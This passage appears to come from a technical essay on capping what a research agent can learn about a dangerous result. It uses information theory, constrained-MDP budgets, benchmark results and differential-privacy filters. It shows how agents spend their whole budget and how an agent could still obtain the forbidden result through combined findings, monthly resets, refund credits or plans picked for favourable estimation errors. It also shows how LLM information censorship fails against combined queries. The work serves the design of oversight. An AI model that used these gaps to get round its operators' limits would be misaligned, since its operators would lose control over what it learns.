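A budget in bits limits how well the agent can guess. Fano's inequality, in the form that Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) give in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, sets a minimum for the probability of a wrong guess among $n$ candidates:

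$$P_{\text{wrong}} \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2 (n-1)}$$

If the agent has learned 4 of the 10 bits needed to identify the target among 1,024 candidates, it will still guess wrong at least half the time.

Findings arrive one at a time, and the chain rule divides the total between them:

$$I(X; Y_1, \ldots, Y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X; Y_t \mid Y_1, \ldots, Y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the information about X that a finding adds to the earlier ones. If the agent's penalty at every step equals this amount, its penalties add up to the information it gains about X from the whole sequence, averaged over the possible outcomes.

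### Findings that combine and findings that repeat

Each charge has to be conditioned on earlier findings because two findings can reveal together what neither reveals alone. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let X be their exclusive-or, written $A \oplus B$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given A, X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A alone provides no information about X. The same is true of B, but together they determine X. If the charges ignore earlier findings, they total 0 even though the agent learns X. The chain rule charges 0 for the first bit and 1 for the second, in either order.

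The opposite happens when two findings each reveal X directly:

| Case | Each finding alone | Sum without history | Second finding, given the first | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is the exclusive-or of the findings | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both findings are copies of X | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The six experiments fit the first case if X is a fair bit, A and C are independent random bits, and B and D are set so that $A \oplus B = C \oplus D = X$. A knowledge set then provides 1 bit about X if it contains a complete pair and 0 bits otherwise. With a budget of half a bit and charges that follow the chain rule, the agent can reach all 36 harmless knowledge sets and none of the other 28, which is impossible with a fixed charge for each experiment.

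Overcharging matters because scientists repeat experiments. Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits, the budget is 1 bit, and the agent has measured the first bit. The agent learns nothing new about X by measuring that bit again, but a charge that ignores earlier results would bring the total to 2 bits and block the replication. Such a charge also overcounts repeated weak evidence, such as flips of the coin whose bias is either 70% or 80%. If both biases are equally likely at first, one flip provides about 0.0097 bits. Charging that amount for each of 122 flips gives a total of 1.18 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn.

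Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, is the extreme case of findings that combine. To split a secret bit among 50 people, a dealer gives random bits to 49 of them and chooses the last bit so that the exclusive-or of all 50 equals the secret. Any 49 shares give no information about the secret, which can be recovered only from all 50. An agent that collected the shares one by one would be charged nothing for the first 49 and 1 bit for the last. An enforcer with the right model could still refuse the last share, but the agent's total charge would not show how close it was to learning the secret.

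### Keeping the agent's belief in the state

The charge for a finding becomes a Markovian cost once the state includes the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it currently assigns to everything it doesn't know. Charges then add up like any other cost, but planning over beliefs is harder than planning over ordinary states.

The belief has to cover A, B and how they determine X, as well as X itself. In the exclusive-or example, the agent gives X a probability of one half both before and after it sees A. An enforcer that tracked only this number would not notice that the charge for B had risen, because seeing B would now reveal X.

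Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, work this out for a household that uses a battery to disguise its electricity use. The supplier sees only the power the household draws from the grid. The leak is the mutual information between the full sequence of readings and the combination of the full sequence of demand and the battery's initial charge. The paper uses the supplier's belief about current demand and battery charge as the state, which makes the leak a sum over steps and the problem an MDP. Without a belief state, the state would have to grow with every reading. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and a Finite Capacity Battery* (2016) and *Privacy-cost trade-off in a smart meter system with a renewable energy source* (2019) use the same approach for homes that generate some of their own power.

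In the simplest version, demand is 0 or 1 at random and the battery holds at most 1 unit. If the household draws a unit from the supplier exactly when the battery is empty, each meter reading equals the demand one step earlier. An information charge that compared each reading only with current demand would be 0, even though the supplier would learn nearly 1 bit per step. If the household instead picks at random whenever both readings are possible, the leak falls to 0.5 bits per step, and Li and colleagues prove that no policy leaks less.

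A charge set before an experiment is an average over its outcomes, so it can be far below what the agent learns from a rare outcome. Suppose 1,024 candidates are equally likely and an experiment tests whether one of them is correct. Its expected information is about 0.011 bits, but in one run out of 1,024 the test is positive and the agent learns all 10 bits. The enforcer can guard against this by basing the charge on each experiment's most revealing outcome, which would be 10 bits for this test every time.

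### Information censorship

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, set an information limit for a language model that answers questions. Here the user is the one who must not learn X, and the model's replies are the findings. Glukhov and colleagues count only what the user learns about forbidden answers. Let $F$ be the set of forbidden answers, $p(x)$ the user's probability for answer $x$ beforehand, and $p(x \mid h)$ the probability after the replies $h$. The expected leak is

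$$L = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\sum_{x \in F} p(x \mid h) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid h)}{p(x)}\right]$$

If every answer is in $F$, the leak is ordinary mutual information. A mechanism that filters the replies achieves information censorship over $k$ questions if the leak never exceeds $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ questions the user asks and whichever prior beliefs from a specified collection the user holds.

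Checking every combination of $k$ questions soon becomes impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from single replies. They assume that the mechanism can't take earlier replies into account, because a user can ask each question in a fresh conversation. If every answer counts as forbidden and each reply alone leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$I(X; Y_1, \ldots, Y_k) \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I(Y_j; Y_1, \ldots, Y_{j-1} \mid X)$$

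The second term measures how much the replies depend on one another once X is fixed. In the exclusive-or example, each reply alone leaks nothing about X, so the first term is 0. But for a given X, A determines B, so the second term is 1, which is the bit that the separate charges missed. The second term is 0 if the replies are independent given X, which includes the case where X alone determines each of them.

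For two copies of X, the dependence term is 0 and the bound is 2 bits, twice the true total. The proof drops a term, $I(Y_j; Y_1, \ldots, Y_{j-1})$, that would have subtracted the overlap.

Glukhov and colleagues also state the bound for cases where only some answers are forbidden, but it can fail in those cases. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.1, and only the answer 1 is forbidden. Let the first reply be a fair bit A and the second be $B = A \oplus X$. Each reply alone leaks nothing and the dependence term is 0.1 bits, yet the two replies together leak $0.1 \times \log_2 10$, or about 0.33 bits. The error seems to be in the last step of the proof, which sums over all answers, although the earlier steps count only the forbidden ones.

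As an example of such a mechanism, they propose randomized response. It returns the real reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty string. If the most revealing reply leaks $m$ bits, then

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{m},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 1 bit over 100 replies and the replies are independent given X. Each reply may then leak 0.01 bits on average. If a single reply can leak up to 2 bits, $t$ is 0.01/2, or 0.005. The user gets a real answer to one question in 200, and the chance of getting none in 100 questions is 61%. The limit applies only on average, so a user who gets an answer may learn 2 bits from it.

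The mechanism fails completely in the exclusive-or example. No single reply leaks anything, so the mechanism never withholds one, and the user receives both A and B.

Harmless questions suffer as well. If safe replies are worthless to the user, the expected usefulness of a reply falls to $t$ times its original value, which is 0.5% in the example. A second result covers every mechanism that limits each reply to $\varepsilon$. Let $W$ be something harmless that the user wants to know. The information a reply provides about $W$ is at most

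$$\varepsilon + H(W \mid X) + J$$

where $J$ is what the reply reveals about the permitted answers to the forbidden question. If X settles $W$ completely and $J$ is 0, the user can learn at most $\varepsilon$ about $W$. If $W$ has nothing to do with X, as with experiments E and F, the bound leaves room to learn all of it. But the bound is only a ceiling, and randomized response stays far below it because it withholds E as often as a question about X.

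An enforcer with a complete record of one agent's findings can avoid much of this loss. It can charge by the chain rule, which lets the agent receive any number of findings unrelated to X without being charged.

### Hiding a secret and not learning it

A neighbouring field studies how an agent can keep a secret from an observer. In both papers by Shi and co-authors, an agent moves through an MDP while an observer sees part of what happens. The observer knows the agent's policy and tries to infer a secret, such as whether the agent ended in a particular state. The agent tries to maximize the observer's remaining uncertainty, called opacity, while still earning a required reward. Older definitions asked only that the observer never be certain, a weak requirement that is met even when the observer is 99% sure of the secret.

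Shi and colleagues give a small example in which memory helps. The agent starts at $q_0$ and has two steps. At each step it can wait or move. A move takes it to $q_1$ or $q_2$ with equal probability, and it then stays there. The secret is whether it ends at $q_1$. At each step the agent spends in $q_1$ or $q_2$, a sensor has a 50% chance of identifying its location.

An agent with memory can wait once and then move, so the sensors get only one chance to detect it. They miss it in half the runs, which leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. A Markov policy can't follow this plan, because the agent is at $q_0$ for both decisions and has to use the same probabilities each time. The best Markov policy waits with probability about 0.55, which leaves about 0.41 bits. Adding the step number to the state would let a Markov policy reach 0.5 bits too.

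Opacity limits what others learn but allows the agent itself to know everything. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (2018) describes a robot that must work out what type of facility it is in to do its job, but must not reveal the type to observers. A research agent that discovered X and kept quiet would satisfy an opacity requirement and still have the forbidden result.

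The mathematics differs too. The observer in both opacity papers can't see the agent's actions, so the observer's remaining uncertainty does not reduce to a sum of per-step costs. A research agent knows its own actions and results, so the total it learns is the sum of what it learns at each step.

Zhang and Shell (2018), in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, study a robot that tracks a panda for conservationists, but poachers may have access to everything it records. The robot must avoid learning the panda's position too precisely, because the poachers may already have copied any details it later forgets. In the one-dimensional version, the robot knows an interval that contains the panda, which must be long enough to protect the panda and short enough to be useful.

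Some pairs of limits are impossible to meet. Suppose the panda can move 2 meters either way per step, so the interval grows by 4 meters. The robot can make one left-or-right measurement per step, which halves the interval. Zhang and Shell prove that dividing it unevenly doesn't help. Suppose also that the interval must stay between 5 and 8 meters. If the robot skips a measurement, the interval grows to at least 9 meters, so it must measure every time. But repeated growth and halving bring the interval closer to 4 meters, so it eventually falls below 5. A lower limit of 4 meters can be met, because the interval can grow from 4 to 8 and shrink back to 4 forever.

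A research project may likewise have no plan that earns enough reward while revealing little enough about X. The research agent also has a disadvantage that the robot doesn't, because X is fixed and the agent's budget never refills. The panda moves, so old information loses its value and the robot can keep measuring.

### Conclusions that take only computation

Shannon information, the kind used so far, assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which knows a theorem as soon as it knows the axioms. If X is a theorem and the agent already has the axioms, $H(X)$ is 0 from the start and the agent is charged nothing for the calculations that lead to X. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points to the same problem with AlphaZero, a program that learned almost nothing by Shannon's measure, even though it reached superhuman skill at board games from the rules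 and self-play alone.

The assumption is useful when the pieces come from experiments. It puts the charge on the second piece, whether or not the agent ever combines the two, as does the rule that counts the agent as having X once it holds a derivation set. But the objection is serious for an agent whose steps include long calculations.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure for limited reasoners. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. An unlimited reasoner could decrypt them, so by Shannon's measure they already contain the enemy's plans, while to anyone else they are useless until decrypted. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that a reasoner can use, and let $K$ be what it knows. Then

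$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid K) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[K](X)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(K \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid K)$$

Here $f[K](X)$ is the probability that rule $f$ assigns to the correct answer, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ is the same quantity for a reasoner that knows nothing. The information in $K$ is how much it improves the best available rule. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is again mutual information.

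Suppose $\mathcal{V}$ contains only rules that turn a weighted sum of the findings into a probability. No such rule predicts $A \oplus B$ from A and B better than chance, so the two bits together give no usable information about X. If the agent then calculates $A \oplus B$ and adds the result to $K$, the usable information rises to 1 bit, and the agent is charged for the calculation. Under Shannon's measure, the agent would never be charged for a calculation, because processing data can't add information about anything.

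In the same example, if the enforcer sets prices with this $\mathcal{V}$ but the agent can compute an exclusive-or internally, the agent learns X without being charged. The enforcer therefore has to know how well the agent reasons. Assuming an unlimited reasoner is cautious when pricing experiments but useless when pricing calculations, because such a reasoner gains no information from a calculation and the charge is always zero.

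Usable information is easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for data with many variables. Xu and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal{V}$ isn't too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. But each example has to pair findings with the correct answer, and X may be a single result that nobody has yet. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for individual cases, which is negative when a finding makes the reasoner's prediction worse. An enforcer who charged by this measure would have to withhold refunds for misleading results, or the agent could use the refunds to get further findings.

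Finzi and colleagues instead limit the reasoner's running time and look for the program that allows the shortest description of the data within that limit. The program's length is the "epiplexity", which measures the structure that the reasoner can learn. The rest of the description's length is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for a reasoner without the time to break the generator.

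Epiplexity isn't defined relative to a particular question, so an enforcer can't use it to measure information about X. The time-bounded entropy of X given the findings fits better, but the chain rule fails for a limited reasoner. The joint uncertainty about two things needn't equal the uncertainty about the first plus what then remains about the second, so step-by-step charges may not add up to the total. The enforcer can avoid this by measuring the information in the whole knowledge set before and after each step and charging the difference, because these differences always add up to the total.

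The theory is still incomplete. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, measures for observers with limited and unlimited computing power can differ infinitely. It leaves a computational form of mutual information to future work. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) treats the dependence on computing power as a fundamental limit on what science can infer with machine learning, one that better engineering alone won't remove.

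### Bits and danger

Entropy counts every distinction equally, whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose X takes 10 bits to specify. Nine concern harmless details, and one determines whether the result works. An agent with a budget of 1 bit could learn that one. An agent that maximizes reward may well use its whole budget, and if it is rewarded for X, it would use the budget on that bit.

Operators can reduce the problem by defining X so that its possible values differ only in ways that affect the danger.

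Mutual information also charges the agent for becoming confident in a harmless answer. Opacity in the papers by Shi and co-authors is symmetric in the same way, because an observer who is sure the agent avoided the secret state counts as equally well informed as one who is sure it went there. Glukhov and colleagues count only forbidden answers and weight each gain by the final probability. Increases from 1% to 8% and from 10% to 80% are both eightfold and worth 3 bits before weighting, but they contribute 0.24 and 2.4 after weighting. The weighted measure tracks danger more closely, but no formula based on probabilities alone reflects how enormously two forbidden answers held with equal confidence can differ in the harm they make possible.

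### Who knows enough to set the price

Every charge in this section requires a model of how findings bear on X. Information censorship requires specifying the forbidden questions, their forbidden answers and the range of beliefs a user might start with. If the model omits the link between X and the pair C and D, the charge for both is 0, and the method fails in the same way as a list that omits {C, D}.

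Probabilities let the enforcer act on a suspicion, which a list of derivation sets does not. Suppose the enforcer thinks there is a 10% chance that $C \oplus D = X$ and that otherwise C and D are unrelated to X. If the agent assigns the link the same probability, C and D raise its chance of guessing X correctly from 50% to 55%, which is only 0.007 bits of information about X. If the agent knows that the link exists, they give it a full bit. The right charge depends on what the agent already understands, which the operators may not know. Information censorship handles such cases by assuming the worst prior in its collection, which here would mean charging a full bit for a pair that is probably harmless.

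The enforcer could also train a predictor to guess X from the agent's findings and charge the agent whenever the guesses improve. This is feasible only when the operators already know X, because they need it to score the guesses. If X is new to science, a predictor that guessed it well would also have found it before the agent did.

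## Why constrained agents spend their whole budget

If using more of its budget brings any additional reward, the best policy for an agent that maximizes reward is to use it, so operators should expect the agent to reach the limit rather than stay comfortably below it. A budget on findings, whether it counts experiments or bits, therefore has to be safe even when the agent has used all of it.

### Why the best policy reaches the limit

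Take the constrained MDP, which limits the average cost over runs to $d$. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. Suppose the best policy without the limit, $\pi_0$, costs more than $d$ and earns more than any policy within it. Now consider a policy $\pi$ that costs less than $d$. The agent could do better by following $\pi_0$ in a share $q$ of its runs and $\pi$ in the rest, where

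$$q = \frac{d - J_c(\pi)}{J_c(\pi_0) - J_c(\pi)}$$

The average cost is then exactly $d$, and the average reward is higher than that of $\pi$ alone, so a policy with budget left over is never the best one. If $\pi$ costs 15, $\pi_0$ costs 100 and the limit is 25, then $q$ is 10/85, and the agent can act as if there were no limit in about 12% of its runs.

The same result follows from the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost:

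$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Suppose at least one policy costs strictly less than $d$, an assumption known as the Slater condition. Then there is a price $\lambda^*$ at which the highest value of $L$ over all policies equals $J_r(\pi^*)$, the reward of the best policy within the limit. Since $\pi^*$ is one of those policies,

$$J_r(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*) - d\big)$$

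But $\pi^*$ costs at most $d$, so the right-hand side can't be smaller than the left. The two sides must be equal, which means

$$\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0$$

This condition is complementary slackness. Either the price is zero, or the policy spends the whole budget.

An agent can have budget left over if it would have stayed within the limit even without being constrained, in which case raising the limit gains it nothing. This can also happen if the limit applies to every run separately and the remainder is too small for another experiment. A real agent may also have failed to learn the best policy.

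### A limit of 0.2 in three states

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) gives a small example with three states. At each step, the agent either stays where it is, with no reward or cost, or takes the risky action and moves to another state, which brings a random reward and a random cost. The average cost per step must be at most 0.2. The agent should always move if there is no limit, but under the limit, the best policy chooses randomly between moving and staying in every state.

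Suppose, for illustration, that each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 0.5 on average, and that the budget allows an average cost of 0.2 per step. An agent that moves on 40% of its steps uses the whole budget and earns 0.4 per step. If it moved on only 30%, it would leave a quarter of the budget unused and earn only 0.3 per step.

Zheng and Ratliff also tried replacing the limit with a penalty, subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. With $\lambda = 1.9$ the agent always moved and broke the limit, and with $\lambda = 2.1$ it stayed in one state forever. The same happens with the invented numbers, where a move is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 at $\lambda = 1.9$, so the agent always moves, and −0.05 at $\lambda = 2.1$, so it never does. At exactly 2, moving and staying are equally good, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose 40%. A fixed penalty therefore makes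 the agent spend too much or nothing, instead of spending up to the limit as it does under a constraint.

A deterministic policy, which never picks at random, can happen to reach the limit exactly. So Zheng and Ratliff go too far when they remark that the constraint isn't active if the best policy is deterministic.

A limit on the long-run average would be a bad way to restrict X. If acquiring X uses 1 unit of the budget once and nothing afterwards, the average over an endless project is zero, so any positive limit allows X.

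### Measured costs in robot benchmarks

Theory describes the best policy, and learning algorithms may fall short of it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode. These are the results for the easiest version of a task in which a robot must reach a series of goals without touching hazards:

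| Method | How it handles cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 27.1 | 10.2 |
| PPOLag | Learns the price | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | Learns the price, with smoother adjustments | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| FOCOPS | Enforces the limit while restricting each policy update | 37.2 | 25.1 |
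| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 33.9 | 94.0 |

Five of the seven constrained methods ended with a cost within 0.2 of the limit. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35, PPOLag adjusted its cost accordingly on every task. They also trained a version of PPOLag from OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, on a walking task from an older benchmark, where its cost oscillated around 25.

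Other results are less consistent. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports costs as multiples of the limit. TRPO-Lag, another method that learns how heavily to penalize cost, had a cost of 1.00 on a pushing task and 1.01 on a running task where unconstrained PPO had a cost of 36.77. But on the running task, PPO-Lag earned almost the same reward as TRPO-Lag at a cost of 0.00, so using the budget brought little or no extra reward. On a button-pressing task, PPO-Lag exceeded the limit by 32%. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, reports that PPO-Lag stays close to the set budget, but that constant adjustment of the penalty makes its cost fluctuate and sometimes exceed the limit.

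*CRAX* also contains clear cases of underspending. On the easiest versions of two tasks, even unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit, with costs of 15.0 and 20.2, so the limit didn't bind. On a task where a six-legged robot had to keep two feet off the ground, P3O earned a reward of 16.6 at a cost of 12.1, while PPO earned 16.8 at 59.5, so using the rest of the budget would have added almost no reward. In other cases, the learning algorithm caused the underspending. SACLag used only 5.4 and 0.4 of its 25 units on two tasks, while PPOLag used most of the budget and earned more reward on both.

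Constrained agents often spend their whole budget, but not always. SACLag's underspending should not reassure operators, because SACLag was also worse at its task. A more capable agent should leave less of the budget unused.

### One unit for each piece

For the six experiments, charge 1 unit for each of A, B, C and D and nothing for E and F. The agent's best plan then depends on the budget as follows:

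| Budget | Best plan | Points | Does the agent have X? | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E, F | 3 | No | 5 |
| 1 | A, E, F | 8 | No | 4 |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | 12 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C, E, F | 15 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | All six | 17 | Yes | 0 |

A budget of 1 is safe. With a budget of 2, the best safe plan is A, C, E and F, worth 11 points, but the plan A, B, E and F is worth 12. An agent with no interest in X still takes B instead of C for the extra point, and it acquires X without exceeding its budget.

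The last column shows the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$. It falls as the budget grows, because the agent acquires the most valuable findings first, and it reaches zero when there are no findings left to acquire. *CRAX* reports the same pattern for PPOLag, which lost much more reward when the limit fell by 10 than it gained when the limit rose by 10.

In-between budgets are worse when the limit applies to the average over runs instead of to each run. With a limit of 1.5 units in every run, the agent can still get only one piece, so it earns 8 points and leaves half a unit unused. With an average limit of 1.5 units, it does A in every run and B in half of them, so it earns 10 points on average and acquires X in half of its runs.

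Different charges can improve on this, but no fixed charges can block both routes to X while permitting both A with C and B with D, because the charges for those two pairs have the same total as the charges for the two routes. The same argument applies to A with D and B with C. A safe budget must therefore block at least one pair from each grouping, and so at least two of the four harmless pairs. Each pair appears in four of the 36 harmless knowledge sets, since E and F can each be present or absent, so the budget removes at least 8 of those sets. Charges of 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 each for C and D, with a budget of 1, achieve this minimum. They block only B with C and B with D among the harmless pairs, and the agent can still earn 11 points.

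Several budgets can permit exactly the harmless sets, which a single budget can't do. Suppose A and B share a budget of 1 unit, C and D share another, and each of these pieces uses 1 unit. The agent can then take at most one piece from each pair, so the two budgets together permit all 36 harmless sets and no others. In general, a derivation set with $k$ pieces needs its own budget of $k - 1$ units. But writing these budgets requires a complete list of derivation sets, and an enforcer who has that list can check the agent's pieces against it directly.

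### Choosing the plan that looks cheapest

So far the charges have been exact. In practice the enforcer would have to estimate them, and optimization makes estimation errors worse.

Suppose 1,000 plans would all use the same amount of the budget, and the enforcer's estimate for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of the 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too low. This average error grows slowly with the number of plans, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 4.9 for a million.

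Suppose the budget is 10, every plan actually uses 12, and the estimates of how much each plan uses have a standard deviation of 1. A plan chosen at random would appear to fit the budget only 2.3% of the time. Among 1,000 plans, about 23 would appear to fit, so an agent that searches all of them is almost certain to find one. Whichever of these plans it picks will exceed the budget, and the agent doesn't have to know which estimates are wrong for this to happen.

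Measuring the chosen plan again with an independent error catches most of these mistakes, because the plan passes the second test only 2.3% of the time. But if the agent may keep submitting plans until one passes both tests, it succeeds about 40% of the time, so the enforcer has to count attempts as well as measurements.

A safety margin can also allow for the search. To keep the chance below 1% that any of 1,000 plans with true costs at or above the limit gets through, the enforcer would have to require estimates about 4.3 standard deviations below the limit. Zheng and Ratliff use a margin of this kind. Their agent adds to each estimated cost

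$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(SA(m+1)\pi^2 t^3 / 3\delta\big)}{2N}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of constraints, $t$ is the number of steps so far, and $N$ is how often the agent has tried that action in that state. (Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14.) With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no true cost ever exceeds its padded estimate, so choosing among the estimates can't exploit an unlucky one. In their experiments the agent never broke the limit while it was learning.

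This protection is restrictive at first. With three states, two actions, one constraint and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin after 100 tries in 1,000 steps is 0.37, well above the entire limit of 0.2. After 10,000 tries in 100,000 steps, it is 0.045. As the margin shrinks, the agent's use of its budget rises toward the limit again.

Such a margin also covers only random error. If the enforcer's model omits the link between X and the pair C and D, every estimate for that pair will be too low by the same amount, and more measurements will make the enforcer more confident in the wrong figure.

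### Margins, resets and refunds

Setting the budget lower than seems necessary, as a safety margin, helps only if the lower budget is itself safe, because the agent will spend all of it. In the example, X becomes possible at 2 units, so a budget of 1.9 prevents it as well as a budget of 1 does, but a budget of 2.1 with a margin of 0.1 doesn't prevent it.

The strictest limit is zero, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses for the methods it compares. A limit of zero on the average cost is also a limit of zero on each run. With unit charges, this leaves the agent only E and F, worth 3 points. A zero limit is also difficult for algorithms that learn a penalty weight, because the weight keeps rising as long as the policy has any cost. Even a small positive limit can cause trouble. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge on any of six tasks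 with a limit of 0.5. CPO reached the best policy roughly within the limit on two of the tasks and failed to converge on the other four.

Resetting the budget is a more serious mistake. Many budgets reset each month, which makes sense for electricity or laboratory supplies. But if the knowledge budget is 1 unit a month, the agent can run A in January and B in February and obtain X without exceeding the limit in either month. The operators could justify a reset only if the agent had lost its earlier findings and couldn't recover them from its notes, its reports or the laboratory's records.

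The order of spending also matters. An agent with a budget of 1 that starts with D doesn't have enough left to run A, and finishes with 5 points instead of 8. The amount spent is a poor way for operators to tell whether an agent is about to obtain X. An agent with a budget of 2 has spent half of it after running A. Running B next would give it X and running C would not, but either would bring the total spent to 2 units.

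Reinforcement learning methods commonly let agents regain budget through good behavior. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds a running total $z$ to the state. Each step changes $z$ by up to 1 in either direction, so good behavior now offsets violations later. When $z$ is positive, the agent is over budget and is penalized for going further. When $z$ is negative, the agent has unused budget and can use it without penalty until it runs out.

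This works for constraints like average delay in a wireless network, which is one of their examples. If it were applied to knowledge, an agent could offset learning X by doing harmless research. Suppose E and F each earned a credit of 1. The agent could run both, then use the 2 units of credit for A and B and finish with a balance of zero, even though E and F did nothing to reduce what it knows about X.

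Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 steps to a million raises $\sqrt{T}$ from 100 to 1,000, while the bound on the average violation per step falls by a factor of ten. This guarantee is strong for a long-run average but weak for a budget on knowledge, because the budget limits the total, which can keep growing.

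### Privacy filters and odometers

The best-developed accounting for a budget that someone spends adaptively comes from differential privacy. In this field, a curator answers questions about a database of personal records and adds random noise to the answers, so that nobody can learn much about any one person. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two databases that differ in one person's entry. A noisy answer $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every possible output $y$,

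$$\left|\ln \frac{\Pr[M(D_1) = y]}{\Pr[M(D_2) = y]}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any output is at most about 11% more likely under one database than under the other. If each of 100 answers has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the basic composition theorem adds these values to give a total of 10. Because random losses partly cancel, the advanced composition theorem gives a total of about 6.3 if the curator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

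Both theorems assume that the limit on each question's privacy loss is fixed before the first question. In practice, an analyst uses early answers to decide what to ask next, how precise the answer should be and when to stop. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, extended the theory to this case with two devices. A privacy filter has a fixed budget, checks each question before the curator answers it, and returns "continue" or "halt". The chance that it lets the total loss exceed the budget is at most a chosen $\delta$. A privacy odometer gives a running upper bound on the loss without setting a budget, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$ that bound is correct at every moment.

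Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the charges as they arise is valid for both filters and odometers. If the budget is 1 and the analyst has spent 0.5 and 0.3, the filter refuses a question with a charge of 0.4 and allows one with a charge of 0.2. The advanced theorem can't be applied to the charges as they arise in the same way. An analyst who chooses when to stop can wait for a moment when the losses haven't canceled, much as an agent that searches many plans finds the ones with favorable errors. A filter can still match the advanced theorem up to a constant factor, but an odometer sometimes can't, because its bound has to hold wherever the analyst stops.

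Later work has made filters more efficient. When the noise in the answers is normally distributed, a filter can add up the squares of the charges instead of the charges themselves, so a budget of 1 covers 100 questions at 0.1 each. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes the state of the art as accounting based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

A filter that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, instead of a single number, would save still more of the budget. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that this "natural" filter can exceed its budget when the analyst chooses each charge based on earlier answers. They calculate the worst case with a dynamic program that combines the loss from each permitted first question with the worst loss the filter would allow afterwards, then takes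 the worst result. The natural filter is valid for every budget only if the permitted questions, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from least to most revealing. Most realistic sets of questions can't be ranked this way. For the most widely used kind of budget, the filter exceeds the budget by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds and the strictness of the budget.

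All of these guarantees hold against an analyst who tries to extract as much as possible, so the curator can let the analyst spend the entire budget. A budget for a research agent would also need guarantees that hold when the agent spends all of it.

A filter avoids the problem with fixed charges because its charge for a question can depend on earlier answers. Suppose A and B are random bits whose exclusive-or is X. If the agent runs A first, A is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, so its privacy loss is 0. Once A is known, the observed B is certain under one value of X and impossible under the other, so its loss is infinite and the filter blocks B. If the agent hadn't run A, the loss for B would have been 0. A fixed charge would have to cover the worst possible history, so it would be infinite for all four pieces, and the agent could run only E and F.

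The curator knows how much of the budget each answer uses because it adds the noise itself, and it can add more noise to make a question fit within the budget. A laboratory's operators don't choose how strongly an experiment's result depends on X, and they may not know how strong the dependence is.

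## How hard history-dependent constraints are to optimize

Finding the best policy under a constraint can be much harder than stating the constraint. The difficulty depends on whether the limit applies to an average or to every run, and on whether findings count toward it additively.

### Expected costs and linear programming

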